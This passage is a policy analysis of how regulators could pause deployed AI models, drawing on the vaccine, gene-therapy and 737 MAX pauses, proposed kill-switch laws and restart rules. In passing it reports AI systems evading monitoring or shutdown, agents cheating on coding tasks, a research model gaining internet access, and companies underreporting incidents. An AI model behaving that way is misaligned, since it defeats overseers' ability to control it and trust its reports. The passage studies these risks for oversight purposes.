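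The agencies recommended the pause but did not order it. Schuchat and Marks's statement used a dose count from the day before but gave no dates for the six reports, so it doesn't show how long the agencies took to act. POZ noted that the CDC's advisers met on 14 April without reaching a decision and scheduled another meeting for 23 April. The agencies lifted the pause that day, ten days after it began, and added a warning about the clots.

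It is hard to tell whether the pause put people off vaccination. The number of Americans vaccinated each day peaked at about the time of the pause and then fell. But every state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April, and many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had a first dose, so the number would probably have fallen soon anyway. A before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the pause's effect. People who lost an appointment could get one of two other vaccines, which limited the harm from the pause.

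### Two patients in Paris and thirty American trials

Babies with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) can't fight infections, and without treatment they die in their first year. At the Necker Hospital in Paris, Alain Fischer's team took blood stem cells from these children, used a retrovirus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. A retrovirus inserts its genes into a cell's chromosomes. The US National Institutes of Health's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003) reported that nine of the 11 treated children gained a working immune system.

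In September 2002 Fischer told health authorities that one boy had developed an illness like leukaemia. The FDA put the three most similar American trials on hold. Science (2003) reported that some experts warned against overreacting, because two of the boy's relatives had also had cancer at an early age. In October the FDA's advisers recommended that the trials go ahead with closer monitoring, but none had resumed when the second case appeared.

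The FDA learned of that case on 20 December. On 14 January 2003, 25 days later, it placed a clinical hold on every active American trial that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. The hold added 27 trials to the three already stopped. Together these were about half of the 60 American trials using retroviruses.

Two cases among 11 children is a rate of 18%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The leukaemias had also taken almost three years to develop, so some of the other children might still have become ill. The NIH's committee concluded that nobody could yet determine the frequency of leukaemia.

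The evidence about the cause was much stronger. In both boys, the retrovirus had inserted at or near LMO-2, a gene that can drive leukaemia. Christof von Kalle, who worked with Fischer on the analysis, estimated that about one random insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to activate it. Because the first case had already pointed to LMO-2, the chance of finding the second boy's insertion near the same gene would have been roughly 1 in 100,000 if his leukaemia were unrelated to the treatment. This is why the committee stopped treating the first case as a possible fluke.

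The insertion alone probably wasn't enough. Each child may have received 500 to 1,000 cells with an insertion in that region, and a third child had such cells with no sign of abnormal growth. The researchers still needed to find out what else had contributed, perhaps the inserted gene's effect on cell growth.

The gene therapy pause is the closest of the three cases to an aggregate trigger, because it stopped many sponsors' products at once. But the FDA stopped the 27 trials because they shared a technique with the Paris trial, not because of the total harm across trials. It had searched the safety reports from all American retroviral trials and found no leukaemia caused by the treatment.

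Counting all gene therapy patients together could have hidden the danger. Thousands of people had received some form of gene therapy without a documented case of leukaemia. Two cases among 2,000 patients would be a rate of 0.1%, compared with 18% in the Paris trial. Similarly, a total across fifty AI assistants can hide one that is dangerous.

### How wide the hold should be

The NIH went further than the FDA and urged researchers to stop enrolling and treating patients in trials that used retroviruses in any kind of blood cell, because nobody yet knew which kind of cell had caused the leukaemia. BioWorld reported that the NIH and its committee could only make recommendations, whereas the FDA could stop trials.

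Even so, the recommendation led Carl June, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, to stop an HIV trial that used mature immune cells, although such cells had been used for hundreds of patient-years without a case of leukaemia. The ethics board at the National Cancer Institute also put off considering a similar trial. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher there, objected that the risk was very different for patients with advanced melanoma. Half of them would live less than a year, so a leukaemia that takes three years to appear was not their main concern.

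In its announcement, which appears in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), the FDA had offered to consider requests to treat fatal or life-threatening diseases that had no good alternative treatment. Researchers would have to tell patients about the two leukaemia cases and monitor the patients for similar illness.

The NIH's committee met on 10 February and recommended limiting X-SCID gene therapy to children for whom a transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor. It found too little evidence to stop the other retroviral trials and said they could continue if researchers reassessed the risks and improved consent and monitoring. On 28 February the FDA's advisers voted 19 to 1 to let certain trials proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative, according to Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’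 Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reported that the panel also wanted the 27 less closely related trials to resume with informed consent and monitoring. The FDA eased the hold in April, about three months after imposing it.

Germany acted after the first case, 17 weeks before the wider American hold. On 17 September 2002, an expert meeting at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), the German regulator, decided that no more patients should receive cells modified with retroviruses. A mouse experiment that produced leukaemia had added to the concern. When Fischer reported the second case, the regulator alerted German investigators within a day, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France* (2003).

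Germany also began lifting its halt earlier. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Commission of Somatic Gene Therapy decides Continuation* (2003) announced the decisions of a meeting on 4 February. One trial using donor immune cells could continue with a new consent form, an arthritis trial needed changes to its design, and an HIV trial had to narrow its entry criteria. A trial that would also give modified cells to patients with an inherited immune disease stayed on hold.

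The London team treating X-SCID suspended its trial in January but was enrolling children again by June, according to the NIH (2003). Italy reviewed its trials one by one, while Japan kept only the trials for severe combined immunodeficiency on hold. British advisers disagreed with the Americans about whether transplants should come first. All these regulators knew about the same two boys, so they differed in how they weighed the risk and how far they thought it extended.

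### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle as the rules required. MCAS tilts the tail to push the nose down when the nose points too high relative to the oncoming air. On two flights, a wrong reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

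| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to use a revised emergency procedure |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft; the FAA reports no data that would justify action |
| 12 March 2019 | The European Union's regulator grounds it; the FAA again sees no basis for doing so |
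| 13 March 2019 | Canada bars it, and the FAA grounds it hours later |

The FAA counted 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft worldwide, 74 of them registered in the United States, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), sent the day after the second crash. It named all 59 operators and expected to require Boeing's improvements to MCAS by April.

Miller and Gillies (2019) reported that about 40 countries had grounded the Boeing 737 Max before Canada did. They included every member of the European Union, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. These regulators considered two crashes of a new model within five months sufficient reason to ground it, but the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause.

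The FAA got that evidence on 13 March. Better satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flight path resembled Lion Air's, and wreckage showed that the aircraft's setup would have armed MCAS. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) noted that the FAA's grounding order came one day after its acting head said there was no basis for one. Boeing also recommended a grounding on 13 March, according to Business Jet Traveler.

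The FAA's higher standard of proof delayed the grounding of the 737 MAX by three days after the second crash, and no other 737 MAX crashed in that time. The longer delay followed the first crash, Lion Air's. Within days of it, the FAA had treated MCAS as an urgent danger, but it relied on pilots to follow the new procedure while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft 135 days after the Lion Air crash, and by then 157 people had died on the Ethiopian flight. When a likely flaw is already known, waiting for a second case can do far more harm than waiting for the analysis afterwards.

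The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), applied to American airlines everywhere and all airlines in American territory. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. Permits allowed flights without passengers so that airlines could move and repair aircraft and Boeing could test its changes. Airlines that disobeyed risked losing their licence to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest could challenge the order in court within 60 days.

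### What the aircraft needed before it could fly again

The order set no end date, and the FAA would lift it once it decided the ban was no longer needed to deal with an emergency. The aircraft stayed on the ground for 616 days, until 18 November 2020, although the FAA had expected the software changes within weeks.

In its final review, the FAA (2020) listed seven problems that Boeing and its suppliers had to address:

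- MCAS relied on a single sensor.
- It could push the nose down again and again.
- Repeated commands could leave pilots unable to raise the nose with the control column alone.
- Pilots had struggled to recognise the failure and respond in time.
- A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display.
- A rare computer fault could also move the tail dangerously.
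- A repair shop had wrongly calibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor without noticing.

The computer fault had not caused either crash. Engineers found it, along with wires that ran too close together, while reviewing the whole system. The pause was aimed at one failure but gave them time to find others, which is one reason it lasted so long. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full-time, for over 60,000 hours in total.

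After the new design was approved, airlines still had to install the software, separate the wires and test both sensors on each aircraft before it could return to service. American airline pilots also had to complete special training. According to a timeline from the FAA (2020), the agency's staff would inspect every 737 MAX built since the grounding and approve each US airline's training programme.

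Because a grounded fleet produces no new crash data, the FAA used simulators and flights without passengers to test whether known faults had been fixed. Conditions for restarting AI deployment could also rely on tests of a repaired model, though a test would need to reproduce the original failure.

### The three pauses side by side

| | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Gene therapy trials | Boeing 737 MAX |
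| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Six cases of a rare clotting disorder | Second leukaemia in one French trial | Second fatal crash |
| Exposure | More than 6.8 million doses | 11 children in that trial | 387 aircraft |
| Time from signal to pause | Unclear; one day after the latest dose count | 25 days after the FAA's medical counterpart, the FDA, learned of the second case | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first |
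| Who decided | CDC and FDA, by recommendation | FDA, by clinical hold | FAA, by emergency order |
| What stopped | One vaccine | 27 trials, besides three already on hold | Two versions of one aircraft, at every US airline |
| Length | 10 days | About three months | 616 days |
| What ended it | Expert review and a new warning | Expert review, better consent and monitoring, limits on X-SCID trials | New design, work on each aircraft and pilot training |

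### Stopping one product or a whole class

Pausing one product does less harm when people can use another. Americans could get a different vaccine, and airlines could fly some routes with older aircraft. A class-wide pause also removes many of the substitutes, so exceptions matter more. The FDA's offer to consider exceptions for patients with no alternative is a good model. If an AI regulator stopped every assistant at once, hospitals and disabled people who depend on one would need similar exceptions.

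A class-wide pause also stops products that may be safe. The FDA could defend this because the 27 trials used the same technique, which could plausibly cause leukaemia, and it defined the class by that technique instead of by disease or company. An AI regulator could pause every product built on a flawed model, which would be easier to defend than pausing all assistants over their combined fraud total.

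The FDA's later holds were narrower, as researchers had learned more about the risk. After a third French child developed leukaemia, the FDA suspended only three American trials, all for severe combined immunodeficiency, as California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy* reported. In 2021 it had holds on several studies that used a single virus-based carrier made by bluebird bio. CGTLive's *FDA Lifts Hold on bluebird BB305 Studies* (2021) reported that the FDA lifted them after evidence showed that the carrier was not associated with cancer in the sickle cell trials. A regulator facing a new kind of AI failure might reasonably start with a wide pause, provided it was required to narrow it as evidence came in.

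### What these regulators had that AI regulators often lack

Each pause covered a defined product or technique. A vaccine is the same in Ohio as in Texas, and an airline can't quickly rewrite an aircraft's flight software. But an AI developer may update its model several times a year, and businesses add their own instructions, data and tools. Officials who pause a model would have to decide how much it must change before it counts as a different one.

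The agencies also knew a good deal about exposure, because they had a count of vaccine doses, a list of treated children and a register of aircraft. The number of aircraft is a cruder measure than the number of flights. California's mileage reports for self-driving cars are nearly as informative as these records, but regulators receive nothing comparable for chatbots.

In each case, investigators needed unusual evidence to find the cause: a strange combination of symptoms, a virus next to a particular gene, and the position of parts in wreckage. A prompt that defeats an AI assistant's safeguards is equally good evidence, because engineers can reproduce the failure within minutes, but a regulator can't work out which product to stop from a count of fraud victims.

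The FAA and FDA had the legal power to stop flights and trials, while the vaccine pause and the NIH's request relied on people following advice. Advice can work on doctors and researchers, who have professional duties to their patients. It is less likely to work on an AI company that expects a rival to keep selling. Even a legal order couldn't shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

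## Ordering, limiting and ending an AI pause

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because American law already gave it that power. When the US government wanted to stop two deployed AI models in June 2026, it had no equivalent law and used export controls.

### Who can stop a deployed model now

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

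The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If such a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, it said, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce completed a review and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

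Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) leaves open whether the order was wise but criticises the method, because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and the company got no due process.

The European Commission has powers designed for AI. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk after an alert from its scientific panel. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. These measures are formally requests, but since 2 August 2026 a provider that refuses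 one has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 contains no numerical threshold and does not oblige the Commission to act when total harm passes a set level. The article deals with one provider at a time. If twelve companies' assistants shared a flaw, the Commission could send twelve requests, but it would need grounds for each.

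China's emergency guidance mostly covers what providers should do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from September 2025 on prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The guidelines sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They rate each incident separately, although a common severity scale would help anyone adding up incidents.

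### What American lawmakers have proposed

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend ways of shutting off frontier models in an emergency (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. Under them, companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

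The governor's summary sets no threshold for how much harm counts as an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) described a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous", which leaves the decision to their judgement. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

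Three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined a national law, the SAFE AI Act, the next day. Jacobs says the act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text.

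The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to a numerical trigger. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under the text of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after any of these events, if it happened outside structured testing:

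- The system's unintended behaviour causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The death and damage figures matter less than they seem, because the other three events require no injury or loss. Read literally, the last one could cover an agent that cheats on an ordinary coding task. Even the best models cheat occasionally, so a determined secretary could probably find grounds for an order in most weeks. But companies could argue that the break-ins of summer 2026 don't count because they began in structured tests.

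The bill also applies to each company separately. If ten companies' systems caused nine deaths each, the total would be 90, but no company would have reached 10. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and only systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

Representative Tom Kean has introduced a separate kill switch bill. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites it and a Senate bill, S. 5417, among recent proposals to require such switches.

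Representative Jay Obernolte is the named sponsor of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the secretary of commerce could suspend a model after making a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's SB 53, so here too the figures refer to a possible future event.

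Senators have discussed a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

| Power or proposal | Test for stopping a model | What one order covers | Status in early December 2026 |
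| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Judgement | One provider's model | Enforceable since 2 August |
| US export controls | Judgement about national security | Two models from one company in June | Commerce lifted the order on 30 June |
| California's recommendations | Judgement that there is an emergency | Dangerous models | No bill yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Judgement that the danger is serious and immediate | Dangerous models | Outline only |
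| AI Kill Switch Act | A number or one of three judgements | One company's system | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Judgement, with numbers in the definition | One developer's model | Bill drafted in July |
| Senate draft | Judgement that the model is unsafe | Unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |

Congress has passed none of these. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

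### The case for an automatic trigger

An automatic trigger saves the time officials would spend deciding, but how much that helps depends on how fast the data arrive. If incident reports take 30 days and a decision takes five, an automatic rule cuts the delay from 35 days to 30, which hardly matters. If the reports arrive within an hour, it cuts the delay from about five days to an hour. Switching off a hosted model is quick. Anthropic had disabled both of its models by the day after the government's letter.

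Companies would also have more reason to believe in the threat of a pause. Suppose a pause would cost a company €50 million and a repair that avoids it would cost €20 million. If officials go through with a pause only one time in five, ignoring the problem costs the company €10 million on average, so it won't pay for the repair. If the pause is certain, ignoring the problem costs the full €50 million, so the company will pay for the repair.

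This incentive is much weaker when the trigger adds up harm from many companies. Under the invented rule for fifty assistants, a company that causes 4 of the 200 monthly incidents could prevent all 4, and the total would still be 196, above the limit of 150. It would pay for the repair and have to pause anyway. Exempting companies with very low harm rates would restore some of the incentive but would let some harm continue.

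Lobbying is a better reason for an automatic rule. An official who is about to stop a popular product will hear from its users, its investors and probably the president's staff. If the law requires a pause once harm passes the threshold, companies can't bargain over a particular pause, though they can still lobby over the threshold beforehand and over what counts as an incident afterwards. Voluntary promises offer even less protection, as Anthropic showed when it loosened its commitment to pause.

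### The case for letting officials decide

The main objection to an automatic trigger is that the incident count can rise without a rise in harm, for example because reports arrived late or a detector changed. An official can check for these causes before ordering a pause.

A total also doesn't show what to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before officials use a kill switch, they need to know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to check that it worked. If fraud losses have doubled, the cause might be one company's voice tool, a downloaded model or a criminal gang that barely uses AI. An automatic rule has to set the response before anyone knows the cause.

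Due process is hardest to provide in an automatic pause that covers many companies, because most of them may have broken no rule. But a company doesn't always need a hearing before the pause begins. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of an order and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The system would stay off while the secretary considered the request. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could get a fast hearing at which the government had to justify the order. A preliminary order would normally come with notice and a chance to fix the problem.

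Large companies may also need a stronger reason to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act caps the penalty for violating its emergency provisions at $20 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year from a model takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of that revenue. The government could also go to court, and the FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations a crime.

For most AI harms, the problems with the data outweigh the advantages of an automatic pause. The exception is briefly stopping one function when companies can detect its harm within minutes.

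### Forcing a public decision by a deadline

A third design leaves the decision to officials but requires them to make one. Bank supervisors already work under this kind of guided discretion. For AI, the law could require the regulator to publish the figures within three days of harm passing the threshold, hear from companies within a week, and announce within two weeks whether it will order a pause. If it decides against a pause, it would have to explain why and publish its estimate of the harm that a pause would prevent.

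Part of the FRONTIER Act is somewhat similar. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce. The secretary would then consider an emergency order, but the summary gives no deadline for that decision.

A deadline also needs a default outcome in case officials miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. If the center didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's staffing and tools. A developer would also gain from handing over its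 documents slowly.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite default. If the secretary doesn't answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the order stands. That protects the public from delay, but it could also leave a harmless product switched off because an agency was busy.

A reasonable default for an aggregate trigger would be a mild restriction, such as a freeze on new releases until officials decide. Companies would then have a reason to supply data quickly, and hospitals wouldn't lose a tool because a regulator was short of staff.

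### How much to stop

Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at several levels, from the hardware and data centres that run AI to the software and networks through which it acts. Someone other than the developer may control the switch at a given level. The action at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader actions tend to cause more disruption. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or shut down the whole centre.

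The right switch also depends on the incident. If criminals are using a commercial model, its provider may be able to cut off their access without other users noticing. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge could require several companies to act together.

An aggregate trigger raises a further question, which is what kinds of use should stop. The main options differ in what they leave running.

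| What stops | Harm it could reduce | Harm that continues | What people lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New releases | Harm from future models | All harm from products already on sale | Better products, and safety fixes unless the law exempts them |
| One function, such as voice cloning | Scams that depend on it | Other scams, and cloning with downloaded tools | Legitimate uses, such as voices for people who can't speak |
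| Autonomous agents | Break-ins and accidental deletions by agents | Bad advice and fraud through ordinary chat | Automated programming and office work |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring or diagnosis | Wrongful rejections and missed illnesses | Harm outside the listed uses | Faster decisions, and possibly better ones |
| All access | Most harm from hosted systems | Harm from downloaded models | Every benefit of those systems |

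Freezing new releases is the easiest option to order, but it is often the least useful. It makes the most sense when each new model is more dangerous than the last. If the harm began with an update, companies could return to the previous version, and customers would keep most of what they use.

The AI Kill Switch Act tells the secretary to consider this option when writing the rules on shutdown capability. It also lists slowing a system down, reducing its computing power and disabling one of its abilities. Slowing a system down could give people time to respond when an agent attacks thousands of targets an hour. It would do little about a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the chatbot can do serious damage in a single slow conversation.

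### Why downloaded models stay out of reach

The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it. Copies can keep working without the developer's permission or an internet connection.

A pause order could still reduce use of an open-weight model. A government could make websites remove the download, stop cloud companies from hosting it and forbid businesses to use it. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company that regulators can reach. But criminals can keep a copy, rent computers abroad or switch to a smaller model that runs on a laptop.

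The proposed laws don't solve the problem of pausing models whose weights have been published. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act covers the developers of the largest models, but a developer ordered to pause a model can't delete copies that other people already have.

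The value of stopping hosted models therefore depends partly on how good the downloadable ones are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If closed models stopped improving for longer than that while open-weight developers abroad continued their work, people could soon download an equally capable model.

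### What a broad stop would cost

The June order gives only a rough idea of how disruptive a pause would be. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, but they could switch to its other models or to a competitor's. A pause covering every provider would remove those alternatives.

Hospitals would have the most trouble with a sudden AI pause. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations could go back to typing notes, but it would see fewer patients while staff adjusted. If software ranks scans by urgency, radiologists would have to rank them by hand or read them in order of arrival, and some urgent cases would wait longer. Hospitals would need notice, a tested backup and probably an exemption for systems with a good safety record.

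Other businesses have built AI into systems their customers never see. Anthropic has an alliance with DXC Technology to put Claude into systems that banks and airlines depend on. If such a system failed, a bank's customers might lose a service without knowing it involved AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to notify users of an order as far as practicable, but a notice doesn't help a bank that has no substitute for the AI.

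An AI pause could leave cybersecurity teams worse off than attackers, who could keep using downloaded models to look for ways in. Suppose a team learns of 30 software flaws a week and can repair 40 with AI or 10 without it. Over six weeks, its backlog would shrink by 60 flaws with AI but grow by 120 during a pause. A pause meant to reduce hacking should therefore let approved defenders keep using AI.

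### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, which gives a little evidence of how fast a company can stop and what it does before restarting. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The announcement came at least 18 days after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

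The next pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

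At that speed, the stop itself adds little to the delay, most of which comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. But the 35 seconds applies to computers OpenAI controls. Shutting down a model inside thousands of other companies' products would take much longer if those companies needed time to move to a backup.

The two pauses also show why pausing for a fixed period isn't enough to establish that a system is safe. If the two-week August pause began on the day it was announced, it ended on about 1 September, and OpenAI had to stop work again less than three weeks later. The two failures may have had different causes, but the first pause evidently wasn't long enough to find every weakness in the company's containment.

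Both pauses concerned one company's training. No customer lost a product, competitors could carry on, and OpenAI decided when to restart. An industry-wide deployment pause would be harder in all these respects.

### When to restart

A pause can end on a fixed date, when engineers have fixed the cause, or when the indicator has fallen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares similar conditions for relaxing an agreement between countries to limit the computing power used in AI training. The ratings below are Finke's own judgements. Accuracy means how well a condition tracks whether the risk has been dealt with, and verifiability means how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met.

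| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness, such as better safety methods | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check but isn't tied to the danger. Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to expire could spend the time preparing to speed up, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. A fixed date does stop a government from leaving a temporary order in place indefinitely. Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it early if the company met them or the risk passed. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date or restart rule, although a company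 could appeal.

The best reason to restart is that the cause of the harm has been fixed, provided that someone has tested the fix thoroughly. Finke describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. A regulator that relied on the private test would have restarted the system too early. Regulators should therefore use independent testers, give them plenty of time and pay them for successful attacks.

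When a failure is new, nobody may know at first what a good repair looks like. Finke therefore recommends an international agreement that runs for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If countries couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A deployment pause could likewise begin before its restart conditions are known, with the regulator required to publish them within a fixed period of weeks. The gene therapy regulators did something similar when they halted trials, then decided which could resume.

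Incidents can fall during a pause even if nobody has fixed their cause. Suppose a regulator switches off a function that causes 80 of the 200 monthly incidents in the invented example. The total drops to 120, below the limit of 150. If the rule allows a restart after three months below the limit, the function comes back unrepaired, the total returns to 200, and the regulator has to switch it off again, repeating the cycle.

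The indicator is more informative after a freeze on new releases, because existing products stay in use and keep producing data. The regulator still needs to check that use and reporting haven't fallen.

### Why a quiet pause proves little

Finke considers the absence of incidents weak evidence that relaxing limits is safe. Under the agreement Finke describes, people would keep using existing AI systems while countries limited the training of new ones. A good safety record for existing systems doesn't show that more powerful ones would be safe. A lack of incidents during a deployment pause is even weaker evidence, because the suspended systems have no users to harm.

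Suppose a flaw caused one incident per million users a month, and one in four incidents is recorded. Engineers think there is a 50% chance that their repair removed the flaw completely. The regulator lets some users back for a month and records no incidents.

| Users let back | Recorded incidents expected if the flaw remains | Chance of recording none anyway | Chance that the flaw is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
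| None | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 78% | 56% |
| 4 million | 1 | 37% | 73% |
| 12 million | 3 | 5% | 95% |

If nobody uses the system, a month without incidents leaves the chance that the repair worked at 50%. Letting 12 million people back gives a fairly clear answer, but if the repair failed, about 12 of them will suffer an incident. If every incident were recorded, 3 million users would give the same certainty, and a failed repair would harm about three of them. The regulator should therefore improve reporting and try to reproduce the original failure in tests before it lets anyone back.

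Even a careful staged restart depends on incident data that nobody has manipulated. Finke points out that someone who wanted restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose. Three deliberate incidents among those 12 million users would look the same as a failed repair.

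## Evasion by companies and attackers, and harms the trigger would miss

If incident reports can cause a pause, every company that files them gains by filing fewer. A company can do this without lying, by searching its logs less often or by counting bad medical advice as an incident only once a doctor has confirmed the injury. Under the invented rule for fifty assistants, such choices would only have to hide three in ten of the 200 monthly incidents to bring the reported total down to 140, below the limit of 150, even though just as many people would be hurt.

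### Not looking

Pollution monitoring offers good evidence of this behaviour, because researchers can compare readings from ground monitors with satellite data. Some American monitors measure air quality only once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found from satellite data that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. The gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal limits.

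Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for pollution monitors that stopped working when pollution was likely to be high. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the US, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. This statistical evidence doesn't prove intent in any one place.

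If a regulator counted AI harm in one known week each month, companies could tighten their filters for that week and relax them afterwards. Counting continuously would prevent this. To discourage gaps in the data, if a company supplied no figures, the regulator could assign it the highest harm rate in the industry until it did.

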